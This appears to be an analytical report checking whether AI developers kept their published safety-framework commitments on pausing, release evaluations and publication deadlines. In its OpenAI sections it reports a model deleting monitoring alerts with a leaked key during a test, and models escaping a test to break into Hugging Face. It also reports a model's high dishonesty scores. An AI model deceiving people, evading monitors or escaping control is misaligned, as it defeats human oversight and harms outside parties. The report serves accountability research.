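| Announcement | A public case "to the extent possible" | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk | OpenAI must acknowledge the change | A Risk Report must cover competitors if marginal risk is part of the case for going ahead |
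| Lower limit | None stated | None stated | Above the other developer's safeguards | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons |

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a broader condition to version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This caveat covers the protocols in general, whereas OpenAI's conditions apply to one type of risk at a time. It doesn't specify how many other organisations would have to adopt protocols, or how similar those protocols would have to be.

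According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the framework that Meta published in April 2026 classes a model as Critical if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk. If a competitor's model would enable the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't do so uniquely. But a model also counts as Critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and that test doesn't depend on competitors.

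### Whether anyone has used one

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to acknowledge using its clause, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't. That silence is weaker evidence that competitors haven't affected the Safety Advisory Group's judgements, because they could do so without any formal adjustment.

Anthropic did not invoke its footnote either. In February 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careless developers race ahead of one that has paused, "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy in advance. To use the footnote, Anthropic would have had to argue that a particular competitor had passed or was approaching a threshold without proper safeguards, whereas rewriting the policy let it argue from what competitors were likely to do in general.

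### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic directly promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Under the policy, if a test suggested that a model was close to the next safety level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the risk. If the analysis confirmed the result, training would resume only once Anthropic had defined the next level and put that level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

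Anthropic also promised in 2023 to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. By version 2.2, in May 2025, it had replaced this promise with one to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". Warning colleagues about a pause is much easier than keeping enough money to survive one, and Anthropic didn't mention the difference in the changelog.

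In Version 2.2, Anthropic still promised that if it couldn't provide the ASL-3 security a model needed, it would not train a model of equal or greater ability until it could. The opening summary still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 removed that description and the general promise to pause. Anthropic's chief executive and board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in *TIME*. It kept the split between Anthropic's own plans, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and the stronger measures it only recommends for the whole industry.

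GovAI points out that this change reversed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if its competitors do the same or it has a clear lead.

The table shows the effect of this reversal in a hypothetical case where Anthropic's newest model is highly capable and needs stronger safeguards than the company has ready.

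| Competitors | 2023 policy | 2024–2025 policy | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is close | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One is close and has weak safeguards | Pause | Anthropic may lower its requirements if it acknowledges the risk and lobbies for regulation | No promise to delay |
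| Anthropic can't tell | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |

Even before the change, Anthropic had a way out of pausing if competitors were careless, which is the case most discussion has focused on. The last row shows the bigger change. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic needed a reason to believe that a competitor was dangerous before it could relax, although the footnote set no standard of proof. Now it needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before it has to delay. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell which situation applies. The case in which it previously had to pause but now has no obligation may therefore be the most common one.

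Anthropic has kept the right to stop. In April 2026, version 3.1 added that the company may also pause in other situations. This is a useful statement of intent, but no outsider could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### The argument that stopping alone doesn't help

Anthropic defends the change by describing a collective-action problem, in which each company would prefer everyone to be careful but may do harm by being careful alone. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops to work on safeguards while the others continue, the least careful set the pace of development. The company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier and its influence over governments and other developers. Its pause could therefore make the world more dangerous.

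Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic had concluded that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*). He added that promises a company makes alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators.

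Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has argued that some companies close behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He expected a company that stopped on its own to look alarmist in the political climate of early 2026. He also thinks the leader of a race is in the best position to propose that everyone stop, so falling behind could make a general pause less likely.

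Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which a company would be right to pause on its own. But he doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise, because so much would depend on the politics of the moment and the evidence of danger the company could show.

Anthropic also argues that the stronger safeguards would be hard to achieve. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause by defining its future safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says this would have undermined the purpose of the policy, and it is right, because a public change is easier to check than an empty definition.

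The argument is persuasive about a long pause by a company with close and careless competitors, but it is a weaker reason to drop the promise for other cases. Anthropic's 2023 policy described a pause in which customers would keep using its existing models while the company worked on security. Such a company would still have revenue and could still do safety research, though on older models. A pause of a few weeks would set the company back far less than one of a few years, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

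A company's carefulness can also change. If Anthropic matches a reckless competitor's pace, two companies will be moving recklessly, and Anthropic has to show that its presence at the frontier does enough good to make up for this. The 2024 footnote claimed only that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The 2026 argument that stopping could make the world less safe requires evidence about both the benefits and the risks of continuing.

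Anthropic has accepted some of this burden. If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, which the old footnote did not require. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

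GovAI accepts that the collective-action problem is real but objects that if, as Anthropic argues, only regulation can stop careless companies from setting the pace, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. Karnofsky considered sufficient regulation unlikely in early 2026. That may have been a fair forecast, but a company with Anthropic's influence can affect whether it comes true.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

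Many people believed Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. One critic reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. *TIME* reported that Anthropic's leaders had for years presented the promise as evidence that the company could resist commercial pressure.

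Karnofsky, by contrast, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that they were meant to push companies to prepare safeguards and to give regulators something to build on. When METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, its proposal included an escape clause for a developer whose competitors were rushing ahead. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for a misleading impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

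Outsiders can't check the private conversations, but the 2023 policy is public and mostly supports the critics. In it, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" and described its next set of safeguards as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. The policy included no exception for ordinary competitors, although METR's proposal had offered one. Anthropic reserved the right to amend the policy but expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level. Readers who expected Anthropic to pause on its own had read the policy correctly.

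After October 2024, a careful reader could have known that the promise was conditional. But the condition was in the seventeenth footnote of a policy that opened with the unconditional version, and Anthropic left it out of the changelog. GovAI thinks Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. That criticism seems fair, and it is stronger than the claim that Anthropic broke its word in February 2026. Anthropic followed its amendment procedure and announced the change openly, so the removal was a weakening by revision rather than an open breach.

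### GovAI's mixed verdict

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks. While the promise was in force, releasing such a model would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. Anthropic could now state in a published report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and they expect this would cause less reaction.

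They worry less than some critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or eventually used the footnote, which would have given it a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk. They would rather it drop the promise, explain why and add new forms of transparency. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

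The preference for honesty is reasonable, but it depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. A promise that a company will probably break can still be useful if breaking it would be embarrassing, as the reviewers' point about public scrutiny implies. The new policy also doesn't remove the incentive to understate marginal risk, because Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, although the board and the Trust now have to approve it.

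Williams and Freund expected much to depend on how other companies responded to Anthropic's decision. They hoped others would copy the new reports, but feared some would use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

### Checking the July 2026 index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reported as its headline finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Seven outside experts graded the companies, using evidence the institute had gathered up to June 3.

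Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to check the finding rather than dismiss it. The headline is based on the index's discussion of safety frameworks, where the evidence varies a lot between companies.

| Developer | What the index reports | What the texts show | Conclusion |
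|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It replaced a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one, depending on competitors | The general promise went in February 2026; promises to delay remain in two situations | Well supported, though "consideration" understates what is left |
| OpenAI | Its updated framework allows it to adjust requirements depending on competitors | The clause dates from April 2025 and has four conditions; a Critical model still needs safeguards during development | Weakened, not removed |
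| Google DeepMind | It has "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions | The discussion identifies no changed passage | Plausible but not shown |
| Meta | It has "also backslided" on pause commitments | The discussion identifies no changed passage; the Critical level also covers risks from continued development | Not shown |

The headline is accurate for OpenAI only in the sense that an exception weakens a promise. When the index came out, OpenAI's framework still required it to hold back a Critical model until it had sufficient safeguards.

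The claims about Google DeepMind and Meta come from a single reviewer. A reader could test the Google DeepMind claim by comparing version 3.1 of the company's framework, dated April 17, 2026, with the earlier versions to see what the company says it will do when a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The company's February 2025 caveat about other organisations makes the claim more believable, but it doesn't show that the company later removed a promise.

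On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced the framework it had last updated in July 2025. The new definition of Critical looks broader than the "uniquely enable" test that triggered Meta's strictest rules in 2025. If Meta did retreat, it more likely weakened what it promises to do about a Critical model. In its recommendations, the institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats on pausing but makes no such request of OpenAI or Meta.

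The criticism also became broader as others repeated it. In the detailed discussion, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index's key findings attribute these words to "reviewers" and apply them to all four companies. Axios then attributed the view to "the panel". A checker should quote the original remark, which was one expert's opinion about the effect of Anthropic's decision.

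## Checking how the text is applied when a model is released

Comparing versions of a framework won't reveal reinterpretation, in which a developer leaves the text unchanged but decides, when it releases a model, that a clause doesn't apply. A checker has to read the framework and the model's system card together, because either one alone may not show the problem.

### The check in four steps

1. Find the clause in force on the day of the release, using a dated copy.
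2. Write down what the clause requires on a plain reading. It is best to do this before looking at the company's explanation, because a good explanation makes it hard to remember what the words suggested without it.
3. Find what the company did, according to the system card, and save the card too, because companies revise them. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected several test results five days after the card's original date. OpenAI (2026) added material to its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22 and again on September 29.
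4. Record the company's explanation, along with when and where it gave it.

The last step is to decide whether the company reinterpreted its commitment or openly breached it. When the answer isn't obvious, it helps to ask whether the company stated its interpretation before needing it, and whether that interpretation would leave another part of the framework with no effect.

Three readings have come up in disputes over releases.

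| Reading | Company and model | Wording that made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| The rule doesn't apply to this kind of model | xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | A limit with no list of the models it covers |
| The earlier test covers this model | Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think | A trigger that depends on what counts as "material" |
| Both conditions had to hold | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | A condition in one column of a table and the duty in another |

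### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's case is the simplest because the company had set a number. In its August 2025 framework, xAI made it a condition of deployment that a system have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK is a test of lying, not of accuracy. It finds out how a model answers a neutral question, asks again in a situation that puts pressure on the model to lie, and counts how often the second answer contradicts the first.

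A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

The condition covers "system deployment" in general and makes no exception for programming models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also says that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model" and gives this as the reason for running most of the tests xAI had run on Grok 4. That reason undercuts xAI's argument that the result can be set aside because the model is meant for coding.

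xAI rated the overall risk as low, and pointed out that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks that could help an attacker. That may be right. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk" anyway, although Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. But xAI hadn't made its limit depend on how capable a model was, and if the test is a poor one, the company should replace it openly. Releasing a model at 71.9% under a limit of 50% is better called an open breach than a reinterpretation.

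xAI's later scores are closer to the limit, and it is easy to misread what they measure.

| Model | Reported score | What it measures | Under the 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Dishonesty | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning on | 47% | Dishonesty | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning off | 63% | Dishonesty | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Almost certainly dishonesty, though Gallagher calls it honesty | Yes, barely |

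Gallagher calls the 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate" and also says it is just below the threshold. But the threshold is a limit on dishonesty, and a model that was honest 49% of the time could have lied up to 51% of the time, which would be over the limit. The 49% seems much more likely to be the dishonesty rate, in which case xAI complied. However, on a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so nobody could be confident that the true rate was below half.

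The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue. The model meets xAI's condition with reasoning on but fails it with reasoning off. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model presents a low risk overall. But the condition doesn't specify a mode, and if customers can switch reasoning off, the failing mode is part of what xAI deployed. This case has attracted less attention than Grok Code Fast 1, perhaps because the better score, viewed alone, is a pass.

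The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure for making deployment decisions when a model breached its thresholds. That would explain how a model could exceed the limit the company had published a week earlier.

For models released in 2026, the checker needs a different text, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31. It lists a propensity for deceiving users among the behaviours xAI tests for. The checker should see whether it still sets a limit of 50% before calling any later score a breach. The test may also have changed, since the contents page of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists one called "MASK-Rectified". A score on a changed test can't show that a model meets a limit set for the original, unless xAI reports scores on both tests.

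### Google and the earlier model's test

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini 3 model more time to reason. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require a model to work out an abstract rule from a few examples. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had tested for dangerous abilities the previous November, had scored 31.1%.

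Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On a plain reading, going from 31.1% to 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 is material. The comparison exaggerates the update's effect, because some of the gap comes from the extra reasoning time, and the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure anything dangerous. But Google called the score "unprecedented", and its *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) also reports gold-medal-level performance on theory problems from the International Chemistry Olympiad, which is closer to the chemical weapons risks in the framework.

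Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

The first reply is a misreading of the clause, which depends on how much performance has increased, not on which model is underneath. The clause exists to cover updates to models Google has already tested, since a completely new model would need testing anyway. If an existing evaluation always covered later versions of the same model, the clause would never apply.

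The second reply is better. The clause that Gallagher quotes requires Google to carry out evaluations but not to publish them, so Google complied if it ran suitable tests before the launch. But Google gave outsiders no way to check which tests it had run. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. "Additional safety evaluations" could mean all of these or one of them.

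A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new, unannounced model. This is plausible. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the Deep Think upgrade as the "technical foundation" for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That could mean that the two use the same underlying model, or only that they share some improvements. If they use the same model, Google's first reply was factually wrong, which would be more serious than reading "material" generously.

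Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* doesn't settle how much had changed. The company warns that it has improved its automated content-safety tests, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

The evidence doesn't establish an open breach, because Google may have run the tests it promised. The argument that the November evaluations were enough is a reinterpretation of the commitment, and it fails. Google can still claim that it complied, but the only support for that claim is its own word.

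### OpenAI's two conditions

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to settle, and it depends on the layout of a table. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this programming model was the first it was treating as High in cybersecurity, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The OpenAI framework has a table with a row for each threshold and separate columns for the ability that defines it, the risk it creates and the safeguards. In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These guard against a model that deceives its developers or works against them while they use it inside the company. The risk column describes a model that could get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, and that description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

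On a plain reading, the safeguards column requires the protections when a model has a High rating and is used at large scale inside OpenAI. OpenAI says it meant to require them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

The system card shows that OpenAI had not put adequate protections in place. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. (In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI argues that its protections are good enough.) In a note in the same section, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to make it clearer in future versions.

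A reasonable argument supports OpenAI's reading. The company calls the entries in the safeguards column "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and its process for choosing safeguards starts by identifying plausible ways the risk could occur in a particular deployment. The protections against misalignment evidently address the risk that begins "In conjunction with". If that risk requires autonomy and the model has none, the protections are not needed.

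OpenAI was also right that the text wasn't entirely clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written in April 2025, concluded that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the safeguards against misalignment, and called the passages on long-range autonomy confusing. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who looked at the wording after the release, did not think it was ambiguous. The earlier reading is better evidence of how clear the text was, because no release depended on the answer yet and there was no dispute to take sides in. It still treated the stricter interpretation as more likely.

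Other parts of the framework favour the stricter reading. The safeguards column already contains one condition, "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could have added a second. More importantly, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability", the argument that a model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous, among the claims that OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report to show that it has dealt with misalignment. Low autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI treated it as a reason why the requirement didn't apply.

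The difference matters because a Safeguards Report needs evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. OpenAI's evidence was limited. It wrote that it lacked "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models complete command-line tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these substitutes and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

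OpenAI had no definitive evidence on whether the model met either condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have treated both conditions as met, and the protections would have been required even on its own reading.

The test results are mixed. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of these exercises, the model set off alarms, found a key that OpenAI had mistakenly left in a log, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI fixed the problem, but the framework's description of the risk is about getting past monitoring, as the model did here. US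 government testers also found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, found much less autonomy. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model didn't finish any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. The model could often find a plausible way in, but "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages". OpenAI may well have been right that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, but the natural place to argue this was a Safeguards Report.

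Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and told followers that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project, which also alleged a breach of California's new AI law, argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. That complaint is fair, because a company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rule can follow the stricter reading until it has rewritten the rule. OpenAI followed the looser reading and announced that reading in the system card for the first model it affected.

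OpenAI's reading is barely defensible. The case is a reinterpretation rather than an open breach, because someone could reasonably read the risk and safeguards columns together. The same reading would be hard to defend for a model that had clearly shown long-range autonomy.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had such a model within five months. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models apparently operated on their own for days. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that OpenAI's February defence no longer worked and asked where the safeguards were.

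Once a model is High in cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy, both readings of the table call for protections against misalignment. OpenAI's remaining argument would be that the models were taking a test, which isn't a "large-scale internal deployment". That reading is possible but not reassuring, because the harm started during the test.

The incident also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, either by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

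Johnston thought a plain reading would put the models at Critical, but acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws the models exploited might not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. This doubt affects only the route to Critical that involves finding flaws. The other depends on whether the attack was new and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, and the public accounts of the incident don't settle either question.

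OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the Critical standard, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. A checker should record this as no explanation, not as a denial. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It didn't name the unreleased model or explain how the incident had affected the assessment.

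### What counts as a halt

In the same statement, published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different upcoming model, had reached Critical. At that level, its framework calls for it to "halt further development". OpenAI instead paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development, as its framework required, although the framework calls for a halt.

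In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Applying the same practice to Astra would have made it Critical from August. OpenAI could say that the duty to halt had not yet begun, because being unable to rule out Critical isn't the same as reaching it, but that would be inconsistent with how it treated GPT-5.3-Codex.

A better defence depends on the word "specified". The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI could specify them just by writing them down. On August 7, it listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. If that list was the Critical standard, the halt could have ended on the day it began. OpenAI had a separate duty to have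 sufficient safeguards during development, and pausing work that fell short was a sensible way to meet it.

The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI didn't describe the list as the framework's Critical standard, either on August 7 or in its longer statement on August 18. In the later statement, OpenAI wrote that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These were demanding measures, and they may have reduced the risk more than a brief complete halt would have.

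OpenAI's conduct therefore fits a reasonable reading of the framework and was not a clear breach. To determine whether it was a breach, a checker would need to know when OpenAI settled on a Critical standard and what Astra work was under way before then.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its *Safety overview*, published with the model later that month, describes stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. It didn't, so it developed and released its first Critical model under rules that left the Critical safeguards to be written later.

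## Tracking promised dates for publication and testing

Only a checker who had kept a note of OpenAI's expected framework update could have noticed that it was missing. A register of dated promises keeps such notes in one place. Each row records what the developer promised, when it was due, what would count as delivery, what appeared, and how many days late it was.

It is best to fill in the first three entries on the day the developer makes the promise. Deciding what counts as delivery takes the most thought, and someone who waits until the document appears will tend to be swayed by their existing opinion of the company. If a promise depends on an event, such as a model's release, the event goes in the "due" column until it happens. If a promise has neither a date nor an event, a checker can still count the days between a model's release and its safety report, but should call the gap a delay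 rather than call the report late, because the promise set no deadline.

This register covers promises due by the end of 2025.

| Promise | Due | What would count as delivery | What appeared | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen companies: publish a safety framework | Feb 10, 2025 | A public text with thresholds and the company's response to them | Six complete texts and probably four partial ones; six companies still had none in December 2025 | About 300 for the last six, and counting |
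| xAI: the same promise | Feb 10, 2025 | The same | A draft in February; the full text on Aug 20, 2025 | 191 |
| xAI: final version of its draft | May 10, 2025 | A text no longer marked as a draft | Aug 20, 2025 | 102 |
| Anthropic: test its models every three months | Three months after the previous round | A completed round of tests | A round that overran, disclosed in October 2024 | 3 |
| OpenAI: report on deep research | No date | A system card | Feb 25, 2025, 23 days after the launch | Can't be shown |
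| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date | A model card that covers safety tests and outside testers | A first card almost a month after the launch; an update on Apr 28, 2025 | Can't be shown |
| OpenAI: report on GPT-4.1 | No date | A system card | Nothing; OpenAI said that none would come | Can't be shown |

### Who met the Paris deadline

The companies that signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to publish their frameworks by "the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The UK government added the later signatories to its page only three days before the summit opened, so it would be harsh to hold them to the same date.

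The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It found that ten companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Six of the ten got an F, and the other four had presumably published something incomplete. So six companies met the deadline if a complete framework was required, and about ten did if any document counts.

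In December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks still lacked six of the original sixteen companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These are probably the six that got an F. If so, none of the companies that missed the deadline altogether had published a framework ten months later.

xAI's lapse is easier to document because the company set itself a second date. It published an eight-page draft in February, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. (The report places the draft at the Seoul summit, but that was nine months earlier.) xAI then missed its own deadline of May 10 for a final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported four days afterwards. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index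 Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still urging the company to improve its "current draft safety framework". xAI (2025) dated the full text August 20.

The company was 102 days late by its own deadline and 191 days late by the one it had accepted in Seoul. Gallagher counts from the Seoul deadline and puts the delay at six months. That seems right, because Gallagher describes the draft as mostly placeholders, and a company can't cancel a missed deadline by announcing another. The register should keep the rows for both deadlines.

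In July, while xAI had only the draft, it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025). The White House commitments include a promise to publish such reports, but xAI never signed them, so the missing report doesn't get its own row under that pledge.

### Reports that came after the model

The companies that signed at the White House promised to report on what their models can and can't do, but the pledge sets no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and advertised that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". That claim made it hard for Google to argue that the model was too weak for the pledge to cover. Fifteen days after the release, Google had still not published a model card, Fortune (2025) reported.

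The first card came almost a month after the release, according to PauseAI, a campaign group. On April 28, 34 days after the release, Google updated the card to mention "third party external testers", but didn't name them.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told *TIME* that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also said that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

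The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, which weakens the complaint about lateness. In its background notes, PauseAI, which published the letter, writes that the late card violated "the spirit" of one commitment. It uses "explicitly violated" only for another, under which Google should have explained whether governments took part in its testing. The second complaint is stronger because anyone can read the card and see that the explanation is missing. The lawmakers also asked Google for a specific timeline for future reports. If Google set one, the last column could give a number for the next late report.

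OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, on February 2, 2025, and published its system card on February 25. On April 14 it launched GPT-4.1 without one. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model," so it would not get a system card of its own, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Two days later, OpenAI published a system card for two other models, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025).

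OpenAI's reason is defensible under the White House text, which covers only models that are more powerful overall than earlier ones. GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, but that doesn't establish that it is more powerful overall. The problem is that OpenAI decides which of its models are "frontier", and it disclosed its decision about GPT-4.1 when a reporter asked, after the model was already on sale. Still, a plain refusal is more useful to a checker than silence, because nobody has to keep waiting for the report.

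### Scoring promises that have no dates

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the White House pledges despite the missing deadlines. They used the pledge's own words to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

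The researchers counted only what a company had itself made public by December 31, 2024, so a zero can mean either that the company did nothing or that it did the work but never published evidence of it.

| Score | Indicators met, of 30 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 25 | OpenAI |
| 80% | 24 | Anthropic |
| 77% | 23 | Google |
| 73% | 22 | Microsoft |
| 67% | 20 | Amazon, Meta |
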